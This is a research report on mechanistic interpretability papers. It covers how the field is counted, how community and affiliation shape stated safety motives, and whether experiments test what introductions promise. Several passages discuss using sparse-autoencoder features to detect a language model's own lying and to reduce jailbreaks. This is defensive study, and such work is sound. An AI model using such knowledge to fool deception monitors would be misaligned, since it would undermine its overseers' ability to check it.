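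The survey is more useful as a warning about vocabulary. Explainability researchers in general have well-established reasons for studying how a model works that have nothing to do with loss of control. An author who writes that a method "supports trust and debugging" may mean only that, and a coder shouldn't read a safety motive into the phrase.

### Three counts of the same field

Researchers who set out to count mechanistic interpretability papers get very different totals:

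| Count | Source of the papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Search for the phrase in Web of Science | 9 | 23 | no full year |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Topic label at five conferences | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues (calculated from their percentages) | Gemini's judgement | 23, at two conferences | 61, at three | 49, at ICLR alone |

For 2024 the totals range from 23 to 61. The highest comes from only three of the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban covered. Gemini evidently identified many papers that a topic label missed, or else included many that didn't belong.

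Kowalska and Kwaśnicka identify two problems with searching for the field's name. The search can miss relevant work, because researchers may not use the term or may publish on blogs and forums that the databases don't index. It can also return irrelevant work, because biologists and physicists use similar words about their own subjects. A search of PubMed, a medical database, returned papers that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of brain tumours. Web of Science returned relevant papers, but few of them. The yearly counts are also rough. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 35 papers for 2022 to 2024 in one place and 24 for the whole database in another.

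Khanbayov and Kurban collected 80,814 papers that five conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract key phrases from the titles and the authors' keywords, then merge different wordings of the same topic into one label. The label for mechanistic interpretability appeared on 100 papers in 2025, more than seven times as many as in 2023, while the total number of accepted papers grew by about 63%. But those 100 papers were only about 0.5% of the 2025 total, and they came from three of the five conferences.

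One forecast is that the topic will reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. The forecast deserves some caution because in a test of the method on earlier data, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to triple in size.

These figures don't show why researchers did the work. Selecting papers by the label "mechanistic interpretability" could also bias a later count of reasons, because the label names a community as well as a kind of research, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that people outside the community may not use it. If safety motives are more common inside the community, a sample of papers that use the label will contain more of them than a sample of papers that use the methods. The first sample would miss, for example, a vision researcher who traces a circuit without calling the work mechanistic, and whose motive may have nothing to do with safety.

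### Safety papers at the same conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on the discussion site LessWrong, covered all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. It used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the AI safety class.

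| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. Scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, had 164. Monitoring had 53, scheming and deception 34, and control 9.

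Each paper appears in only one subdomain, since the subdomain totals add up to exactly 2,328. A paper that used an SAE to look for signs of lying could be under interpretability or under scheming and deception, but not both. The 657 interpretability papers may therefore include many that cite deception or oversight as their main purpose. The published totals don't show how many, so the 34 shouldn't be read as the number of papers that cite deception.

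The study also scores how central safety is to each paper on a seven-point scale, much like a scale that separates a main purpose from a passing mention. A breakdown of these scores for the interpretability papers would be more informative than the subdomain total, but it would still cover only papers that the model had already classified as safety research.

The write-up reports no comparison with human labels. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until the classifications seemed fair by their own criteria, which probably removed some obvious mistakes but doesn't measure how many remain. They describe the boundary between safety and explainability as inherently fuzzy. They published the full instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check individual decisions.

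Because safety papers are rare, even a low rate of false positives would matter. If the model had wrongly flagged 1% of the other papers, those mistakes would account for about 535 of the 2,328. The rate must have been lower in the early years, since the model flagged only 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019 and so can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.3% of them. It may have been higher in later years, when many more authors were writing about aligning language models or testing them with harmful prompts, often for practical reasons. That change in vocabulary could explain part of the 25-fold rise in the share of safety papers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

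### Why counting interpretability as safety is circular

To measure how often SAE and circuit papers cite safety, someone has to collect the papers by their method, regardless of whether they mention safety, and then read them for motives. Suppose that researchers have written 200 such papers and that 60 of them give a safety motive, so the true share is 30%. If a librarian files all interpretability under safety, all 200 will be on the list of safety papers, and anyone who relies on that list will count 100% of them as "safety papers". If the librarian lists only the 60 that mention safety, the share on the list will again be 100%.

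Several published lists group papers by method, regardless of motivation. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of an online overview of AI safety research, has 44 papers under the heading "Sparse Coding". It describes the category as decomposing a model's activations into interpretable features. An SAE paper motivated by curiosity about how models represent grammar would fit that description. The list helps safety researchers find relevant work, but the count of 44 isn't evidence of why the papers were written.

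*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) similarly counts 19 mechanistic interpretability papers as safety research by AI companies. It includes the category on the grounds that powerful interpretability tools could show whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what its goals are and whether it is being deceptive. This is a good argument that the research might matter to safety, but it may or may not appear in the 19 papers themselves.

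Another way to build a list of AI safety papers is to follow citations. For the LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the compiler asked Anthropic's model Claude to find as many safety papers and existing lists as it could, which produced about 350 papers. The compiler then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude selected and read about 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety research. The database now has close to 4,000 papers.

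This rule can also pick up papers that share a method but not a motive. New SAE papers normally cite earlier ones, whatever their purpose. If a new paper cited three that were in the starting set, it automatically became a candidate, and its inclusion then depended on how Claude interpreted "AI safety". The compiler acknowledges that the starting set also affects everything that follows.

The compiler, who had spent about a month in the field, has the impression that most of these papers aren't substantive, and believes the vast majority of published papers come from people pursuing publications, citations and academic jobs rather than trying to prevent a catastrophe. The database doesn't measure researchers' private motives. But the compiler's view illustrates why a paper's presence on a safety list is weak evidence that it states a safety motive, and even weaker evidence that the motive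 is sincere.

### How far the counts narrow the answer

It would help to know how DeepSeek V4 Flash decided which papers counted as safety work. If it included all interpretability research, its count of 657 papers reflects only their topic. If it required the title or abstract to mention a safety problem, the count is a much better measure of how many papers state a safety motivation.

The published totals show that the model didn't count every explainability paper as safety research. The percentages in Moshkovitz and colleagues imply about 150 explainability papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only 101 safety papers of any kind that year at those two conferences and ICLR combined. Even if all 101 were about explainability, about a third of the 150 must have been classed as something else.

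It may still have counted every SAE and circuit paper. A rough calculation shows how much room the figures leave:

1. The six conference editions that Moshkovitz and colleagues studied accepted about 17,700 papers, according to the totals in Khanbayov and Kurban.
2. Explainability therefore made up about 3.5% of accepted papers (617 of 17,700), and mechanistic interpretability about 0.75% (133 of 17,700).
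3. At the same rates, the 55,794 papers in the safety study would include about 1,940 on explainability, of which about 420 would be on mechanistic interpretability.

On these assumptions, the 657 papers that DeepSeek filed under interpretability are about a third of all explainability papers. The 657 could include all of the estimated 420 mechanistic papers, but they could just as well include few of them and be mostly other kinds of explainability research. The estimates could be far off, because the rates surely varied from year to year and the two studies defined explainability differently. More accurate estimates still wouldn't show how many papers are in both groups, because no published total gives that overlap.

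Cunningham and colleagues cited deception, while Zhang and Nanda gave practical and scientific reasons instead. The share of papers with a narrow safety motive is therefore above zero and probably below 100%, but it could be almost anywhere in between. From the reviewers' impressions, I would guess that some kind of safety motive is common and that deception in particular is cited less often, but this guess is as much about the field's reputation as about its papers.

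### Papers that someone could count

The data files behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* might answer this directly with fairly little work. The study's website lists only the 2,328 papers that the model classed as safety research, so searching it for "sparse autoencoder" or "circuit" shows how many of those papers are in that class, but not how many are in the others. The researchers have also released their data files and code. If the files include the papers in the other three classes, anyone could select SAE and circuit papers from all 55,794 by method and count how many were and were not classed as safety research.

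The result would need checking by hand. The checker should be able to use the model's published reasoning to separate papers flagged because they mention deception or oversight from papers flagged because the model classifies interpretability as a safety topic. The count would also be somewhat low, because the model was given only titles and abstracts.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) provides a suitable collection for SAEs alone. It covers 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026, chosen from 194 candidates. It classifies each study by the design of its dictionary, what the researchers did with the features, and its function in language processing. Function is the closest of these to a motive, but it describes a use, and the same use can serve different motives. For example, researchers can steer a model's output to make it safer, to improve its style or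 to test whether a feature does what its label suggests.

Two people could read the introductions of all 138 studies in days. The studies aren't a random sample of SAE research on language models, and they leave out most circuit research, so the result would apply mainly to SAE studies that reviewers consider worth including. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be at most about eight percentage points, small enough to tell a rare motive from a common one.

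*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) has a broader selection rule, which includes research on circuit analysis, SAEs, steering vectors and related methods from 2018 onwards and excludes explanations that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Because the rule depends on method, it avoids the circularity of drawing papers from a safety list. But the review also gives priority to "high-impact, actionable research", which probably favours papers with a practical purpose over those written out of scientific interest. Anyone reusing its selection criteria to count motives would have to drop that preference.

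Coding on this scale is practical. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) annotated 186 claims in 50 mechanistic interpretability papers, although it compared the claims with the methods and didn't record the papers' motivations.

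## Who writes the papers, and does affiliation change the stated reasons?

Many SAE and circuit papers come out of two research communities. One grew out of natural language processing and began by asking what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning. The other formed around the idea that understanding AI systems could help prevent a catastrophe. One might expect the second community to cite safety more often, but no one seems to have checked whether it does. Comparing two similar circuit papers shows that authors with ties to safety organisations don't always mention safety in their introductions.

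### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the first community to about 2016, when language researchers began publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks. They trained probes, studied attention patterns and looked for neurons that tracked syntax or sentiment. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at the ACL conferences, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track.

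The second community began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's decision. Circuits were a new direction for vision research. But when the community turned to language models in 2021, other researchers in that field already had similar goals and methods.

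The newcomers differed mainly in background and motivation. Many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. One of their main routes into the field was MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in online chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. A count of conference papers alone therefore misses much of the early work by the researchers who were probably most likely to cite safety.

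When the newcomers started submitting to conferences, language researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including earlier versions of its own ideas.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers now use the word:

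- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn its input into its output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on AI interpretability, especially on language models.

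A probe that predicts a word's grammatical role from a model's activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained it.

Even insiders have struggled to draw a technical boundary around the field. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

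Saphra and Wiegreffe call a paper mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and assign it to the language-processing community if the authors have close ties to interpretability research at ACL. This rule doesn't depend on the paper's stated purpose, so it is suitable for testing whether community affects stated motivation, as long as coders don't guess an author's background from the paper's safety language. But it requires biographical information that papers rarely provide, and it doesn't clearly cover a vision researcher with ties to neither group.

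### How the label spread

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and student interest have led established language researchers to adopt the mechanistic label. They point to millions of dollars in grants from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize catastrophic risks. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who observed that PhD applicants were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at many elite universities discuss it and existential risk over meals.

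If this account is right, the label has become weaker evidence of a safety motive over time. A researcher who called a paper "mechanistic" in 2022 had probably come through the alignment community. By 2025, when 100 papers at the major conferences had that topic label, the researcher might have been a linguist who wanted students to notice the work.

The account was written by two participants in this history. Both had published on the language-processing side before the newcomers arrived, but they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda as well as with Belinkov. Much of their evidence for the dispute comes from social media posts. They don't estimate how many researchers belonged to each community, how many changed their label, or how many papers from either side cited safety.

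They also don't present safety as the language researchers' main purpose. They write that social responsibility, curiosity and the wish for better tools motivate both communities, and they associate concern about catastrophic risk with many of the mechanistic researchers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite this history when they say that AI safety unites the two communities, which is a stronger claim than the history makes.

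### Why affiliation is hard to code

Even whether authors work at a university or a company is hard to establish for thousands of papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, tried to do this for AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They collected the authors' institutions from online databases and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. If the institutions weren't enough to label a paper, the model used the authors' email addresses. This second step raised accuracy from 87% to 93% on 100 papers that the researchers checked by hand.

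That is good accuracy, but the model left 16,462 (37%) of the 44,832 papers from 2025 as unknown. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these and found that 62% were academic and 30% were mixed, with both university and company authors. If those shares hold for all the unknown papers, about 28% of the year's papers were mixed, and giving each one a single affiliation would misdescribe it.

Coding ties to safety organisations would be even harder. The email rules classify ".ai" addresses as industry and government addresses as academic, and leave some ".org" addresses as unknown. A researcher at a non-profit safety laboratory could therefore be classed as industry or unknown, and one at a government safety institute would be classed as academic.

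Authors can also have ties that their employer's name doesn't reveal. This report calls authors safety-affiliated if an organisation whose declared purpose is AI safety has employed, trained or funded them. An author can easily have one of these ties without the others. For example, a doctoral student may have learned interpretability at MATS but work at a university and live on a government scholarship. Personal history can be a fourth kind of tie, since someone may have spent years on an alignment forum without ever receiving money from a safety organisation.

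Mistakes in coding affiliation tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose 60% of papers by safety-affiliated authors give a safety motive, compared with 20% of other papers, and the two groups are equally large. If the coder misclassifies a fifth of each group, the measured rates will be 52% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and 28% (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60), a gap of 24 percentage points instead of the true 40. A study that finds only a small difference may therefore have measured affiliation badly.

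### Papers from AI companies

Companies provide a comparison group outside academia. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers 80 papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, and classifies 19 of them (24%) as mechanistic interpretability. Only research on incorporating human feedback into training had more, with 31 papers.

The researchers attributed a paper to a company if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. The rule is clear, but the order of authors can decide the result. A paper by one company researcher and five university researchers counts as company research if the company researcher is listed first, but otherwise only if the company has posted it.

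The 19 papers can't show how often company authors cite safety, since they too come from a list of safety research. Most of them also come from one company, Anthropic. In one passage the researchers credit it with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, which conflicts with their total of 19, but 12 is a majority of either number. The researchers suggest that the focus on interpretability may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than the incentives that all companies share.

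A fair comparison would select company and university papers by method and then code their introductions by the same rules. Even then, a difference between the groups might reflect Anthropic's habits more than those of companies in general.

### Two circuit papers

Comparing papers with similar experiments is one way to separate affiliation from subject matter. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, both set out to automate the search for circuits. They worked mainly with small models, especially GPT-2 small, and both used the names task and a task where the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

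Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted input. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the connection. On the task with the years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

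Testing connections one at a time takes a lot of computing, so Hanna and colleagues improved a faster method that estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. The existing version measured sensitivity only at the original input and could miss an important connection if the output was insensitive there. The new version averages sensitivity over five points between the original and corrupted inputs.

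The two sets of authors have different employers but share some ties to safety funding:

| | Conmy and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Listed affiliations | University College London, Cambridge, FAR AI, one independent researcher | University of Amsterdam, Technion |
| Safety training | Support from Redwood Research's REMIX programme | None mentioned |
| Grants or computing | Computing from FAR AI, Conjecture and Hofvarpnir Studios | OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, Open Philanthropy grant for AI alignment, two Israeli and Canadian-Israeli science funders |
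| Safety motive in the introduction | Absent | Absent |

FAR AI and Redwood Research are AI safety non-profits, and part of the work on ACDC was done at Redwood. Yet the introduction by Conmy and colleagues doesn't mention deception, alignment or oversight. They write that new capabilities in language models have drawn attention to what causes those capabilities, that the models are still widely seen as black boxes, and that the need for manual inspection is holding back research on larger models. These reasons fall under scientific understanding and method repair in the codebook.

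Hanna and colleagues give similar reasons. Testing every connection in a large model takes too much compute, and an unfaithful circuit could mislead anyone who studies it. One of their six tasks measures gender bias in sentences that begin with phrases such as "The nurse said that". They use it as a test case that earlier researchers had studied, so it doesn't count as a safety motive.

The ACDC paper does mention safety in its impact statement, which is in an appendix. Conmy and colleagues write there that transparency is important for the safe development of AI systems, and cite an overview of catastrophic AI risks. They hope interpretability will help researchers predict models' behaviour and fix errors, but warn that it could also make AI systems more capable or help people steer them towards harmful behaviour. A coder would mark safety as absent from the introduction and as a passing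 clause in the impact statement.

The stated reasons therefore barely differ where the experiments are alike. But this pair may not compare safety-affiliated authors with others, depending on how affiliation is defined. If it means employer, only one author across the two papers, at FAR AI, is safety-affiliated. If it means training, the ACDC team is safety-affiliated and Hanna and colleagues are not. If it means funding, both teams arguably are. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, which funded Hanna and colleagues, have purposes besides AI safety, so a strict coder would count neither as a safety affiliation, but a coder who looked at the purpose of the grants would count both.

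The two papers are no easier to sort by research community. Belinkov, who had criticised mechanistic researchers for ignoring older work, co-wrote the second paper. Yet Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues, probably the same one, as an example of mechanistic research on circuits. Both teams thank Nanda for his advice.

The pair shows that safety-affiliated authors don't always present their work as safety research. Cunningham and colleagues, who had similar connections and built on a proposal from the Alignment Forum, did introduce their SAE paper by citing the risk of deception.

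### Two papers on SAE design

A second pair of papers proposes improvements to SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the design to deal with shrinkage, the tendency of the sparsity penalty to make every coefficient too small. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduces a more stable way to learn the dictionary for vision models. Judging by their titles, both teams' immediate reason for the work was to repair the method.

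This pair is better evidence of how hard affiliation is to code than of deeper motives. *Archetypal SAE* acknowledges that one author received a grant from OpenAI's Superalignment programme and support from Open Philanthropy and two other charitable organisations. A coder would have to decide whether one author's funding makes the whole paper safety-funded. If it does, large teams will count as safety-affiliated more often than small ones, simply because they have more members who might hold such a grant.

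The same paper cites a review of the challenges of making large language models aligned and safe. A keyword search of the full text would find "alignment" and "safety" in the review's title, but neither the citation nor the grant is a stated motivation.

The acknowledgements in the gated SAE paper cover ideas, feedback and code. According to a separate list of author contributions, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy, first author on the ACDC paper, led the writing. Conmy had listed himself as independent in the ACDC paper and given a Gmail address, so a coder couldn't determine his background from that entry. Because he worked on a paper in each pair, the four papers also aren't independent observations, and his preferences may have shaped how two of them present their purpose.

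Four papers can illustrate the problem but are too few for an estimate. If half of all circuit papers gave a safety motive in the introduction, two chosen at random would both lack one a quarter of the time. These papers also weren't chosen at random. If 50% of safety-affiliated papers and 30% of others gave such a motive, a researcher would need about 90 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the affiliation codes were unreliable.

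### Incentives to mention safety or leave it out

Authors may have something to gain from presenting their work as safety research, or from not doing so. There is some evidence that these incentives exist, but hardly any that they change what authors write:

| Incentive | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Safety-minded funders have paid for interpretability research, including by university authors | Authors add safety language to please these funders |
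| Students and recruits | Saphra and Wiegreffe report strong student interest in mechanistic interpretability | A safety motive attracts more students than the label alone |
| Reviewers | None specific to SAE or circuit papers | Some reviewers reward safety claims, while others see them as speculation |
| Venue customs | Mechanistic researchers prefer machine-learning conferences and new workshops to ACL venues | Authors write more about safety for some venues than for others |
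| Impact statements | Conmy and colleagues discuss safe development in theirs but not in their introduction | Conference rules lead authors to mention safety when they otherwise wouldn't |

The evidence on grants is the strongest, but it can mislead. Hanna and colleagues had money for alignment research, yet their introduction gave only technical reasons. They or their funders may have made a safety case in the grant application, where it would matter more. Or the funders may have wanted better tools and not minded how the authors presented them. Comparing applications with the resulting papers could show whether safety motives disappear between the two.

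Funders who care about safety may also choose researchers who already cite it, so even if safety framing is more common in funded papers, that wouldn't prove that grants cause it. Comparing papers that the same researchers wrote before and after receiving a grant would help.

An author might avoid mentioning deception because a reviewer could reasonably ask how a result about names in GPT-2 bears on it, or might mention it to persuade a reviewer that a small technical improvement matters. Readers can't tell which happens more often without drafts or reviews to compare.

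*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that companies have further reasons to support this research. Impressive interpretability results could help them recruit technical staff, satisfy rules on explainable decisions and design more useful systems. But companies might also fear that progress would encourage stricter rules. These are the researchers' judgements about incentives, not evidence of what company authors write in their papers.

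Academics also have practical reasons to work on interpretability. The same researchers consider it well suited to academia because much of the work doesn't require the largest models and it readily leads to publications. An academic could therefore choose to study SAEs or circuits for these reasons without having any view about catastrophic risk.

Mechanistic researchers have often written for forums as well as conferences, so one could test the effect of venue by comparing the forum and conference versions of the same projects. The authors and experiments would stay the same while the audience changed. If a safety motive appeared in the forum posts but not in the conference introductions, that would suggest that authors adapt their stated reasons to their readers.

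## Do the experiments test what the introductions promise?

In four well-known SAE and circuit papers from 2023 and 2024, the experiments test the immediate aims well, such as making features easier to interpret. Only one of the four introductions mentions deception, and that paper has no experiment on it. No one seems to have counted how often papers state a motive that their experiments don't test. Two studies from 2026 cover more papers, but they compare researchers' claims with their methods and don't examine whether the experiments serve the stated motive.

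### What counts as a match

An experiment matches a stated motive if three conditions hold:

1. The authors name a problem that is specific enough to test.
2. They measure something that would change if the problem got better or worse.
3. They compare the result with what a simpler method achieves on the same problem.

Suppose researchers want to make a chatbot harder to jailbreak. Suppressing one SAE feature cuts the share of jailbreaks that succeed from 40% to 10%, and adding a warning to the chatbot's instructions instead cuts it to 8%. The experiment matches the motive, even though the warning worked better, because it measures whether the SAE helps against jailbreaks. Without the warning as a comparison, readers would know that the SAE works but not whether a simpler method works as well. If the researchers had measured only how well the feature's label predicts its activations, readers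 wouldn't know whether the SAE helps against jailbreaks at all.

When a paper's motive is scientific, the comparison is usually with a simpler explanation rather than a simpler method. For example, researchers who believe that three attention heads carry a piece of information can also disable three random heads and check whether this does less damage.

Most papers give several motivations, which need to be assessed separately because the experiments can fully match the immediate one without testing the more distant one.

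### A broken chain, from deception to reconstruction error

A hypothetical paper might claim that SAEs will help detect deception, then report that its SAE reconstructs activations on ordinary web text with less error than earlier SAEs. That result has little to do with detecting deception.

Reconstruction error is averaged over all tokens, so it barely reflects how well an SAE captures rare features. Suppose the average squared error is 0.25 per token, and the model has a direction for deception that is active on one token in 100,000, with a strength of 2, and is perpendicular to everything else. Missing this direction altogether adds 2² = 4 to the squared error on those tokens, which raises the average by only 0.00004, to 0.25004. Missing a direction of the same strength for a common phrase, active on one token in 1,000, would raise the average a hundred times as much. If the dictionary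 has room for only one of them, training will favour the phrase, and the published error will look excellent even though the SAE has missed the deception direction.

Ordinary web text is also the wrong place to look for features that detect a model's own deception. It contains plenty of writing about deception, such as novels with con men in them. A feature that activates on a con man's dialogue could easily get the label "deception" but might not activate when the model itself is misleading a user.

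Even a low error wouldn't show that the features correspond to the concepts people care about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Shruti Joshi, Aaron Mueller and colleagues, points out that different sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the training objective. Concepts that always occur together in the data can't be told apart either. For example, if the honest statements in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature for formality will look the same as a feature for honesty.

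The comparison in the invented paper is with other SAEs, so it helps a reader choose an SAE but not decide whether to use one at all.

To test whether the features detect lying, researchers could collect conversations in which the model is known to be lying, along with honest conversations on the same topics and in the same tone. They could pick the most promising features using half of the conversations, then measure how many lies those features detect in the other half and how many honest answers they wrongly flag. The natural comparisons would be a probe trained on the same activations and a second model that only reads the conversation. Reconstruction error would still be worth reporting as a check on the autoencoder.

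### An SAE paper that mentions deception

Cunningham and colleagues' experiments are much better than those in the invented paper, but they have a similar gap. The abstract doesn't mention safety and ends with the hope of making models more transparent and steerable. The introduction cites the risk of deception and says the goal of mechanistic interpretability is to reduce such risks by explaining how networks compute their outputs. The conclusion is more ambitious and describes "enumerative safety", the dream of guaranteeing that a model won't do anything dangerous, such as deceive, by listing all of its features. Under the codebook, this counts as a narrow safety motive and as one reason among several.

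The immediate motivation is that neurons are hard to interpret, and the experiments test this well. The researchers scored 150 features from each of several methods by how well a written description predicted their activations. They compared SAE features with neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two older, simpler techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions. SAE features scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 of Pythia-70M, ICA did about as well.

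They then tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. In the names task, they ran Pythia-410M on a sentence about Alice and Bob and on a copy with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They copied feature activations from the second run into the first, a few at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for Vanessa. SAE features brought the predictions as close as PCA directions did, with fewer and smaller changes. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to depend on sparsity.

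They also studied individual features by hand. One activated on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as in "let's". They traced another, which predicted closing brackets, back to features in earlier layers.

The paper's experiments don't measure deception. The two models are small text predictors that probably couldn't carry out a deceptive plan, and no experiment compares true statements with false ones. The paper doesn't claim to test for deception, and offers its technique only as a step towards enumerative safety.

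Cunningham and colleagues do test one precondition for enumerative safety, and their SAEs don't meet it. A guarantee based on a list of features needs the list to be complete, but they acknowledge that their dictionaries don't capture all the information in a layer, as the rise in perplexity showed. In the layers that process each token separately, many features never activated. In one example, fewer than half the features in a dictionary twice as large as the layer might be active enough to interpret.

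### A circuit paper with a scientific motive

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tries to answer a common criticism of circuit research, which is that if a model uses a different circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. The introduction gives this criticism as the reason for the work and doesn't mention safety.

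"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the indirect object identification task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, with a question about colours. The colour prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. The paper uses GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did badly on the colour questions. Path patching showed that the model handles both tasks in a similar way, by detecting a repeated word, using the repetition to decide where to look, and copying the answer. Of the 32 heads that were important in either task, 25 (78%) were important in both.

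A high overlap would mean little if all circuits shared most of their heads. The researchers point out that in GPT-2 small the circuit for completing years shares essentially no heads with the names circuit. They also tested the three heads that seemed to indicate which object the question was about. When they blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the accuracy of picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

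The last experiment tested a prediction. The inhibition heads from the names circuit were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same with another head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The heads that copy the answer also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the researchers had expected from the names circuit.

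The experiments match the scientific motive closely. The problem is specific, the measurements could have gone the other way, and the researchers compared the attention heads they had identified with random ones. The experiments would be a poor match for a paper about fixing errors, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could redirect the heads, so the method couldn't answer a new question by itself. They also didn't compare it with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) or a better prompt. They accordingly call it a proof of concept.

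Merullo and colleagues mention auditing only in their discussion. They write that auditors currently catch bad behaviour after a model is in use, and that knowing the basic steps a model relies on could help people anticipate it. The experiments support this a little, since a circuit from one task helped predict what would happen in another. But both tasks involve choosing one word from a short list, and neither involves bad behaviour. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this study, and a later one that varied the wording of the names task, as evidence that circuits can be reused, but warns against assuming that they will or won't be reused in a new setting.

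### Four papers side by side

The two papers on automated circuit discovery, by Conmy and colleagues and by Hanna and colleagues, can be judged in the same way:

| Paper | Main stated motive | Safety in the introduction | Model | Tasks | Main measures | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Find interpretable features; reduce risks, including deception | Narrow; one reason among several | Pythia-70M and 410M | Web text; names | Description scores; number of features patched | Good for interpretable features, none for deception |
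| Merullo and colleagues | Learn whether circuits carry over between tasks | Absent | GPT-2 Medium | Names; colours | Shared heads; accuracy after intervention | Good |
| Conmy and colleagues | Replace manual inspection in circuit discovery | Absent | Mainly GPT-2 small | Names; years; others | Recovery of known connections | Good where people already knew the circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Find faithful circuits faster | Absent | Mainly GPT-2 small | Six, including names, years and gender bias | Faithfulness | Good for small models |

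These four papers are examples, and they can't show how often experiments match stated motivations or whether the match has improved since they were published. They are influential papers from the early part of the period, all four use the names task, and the models they study are far less capable than current ones.

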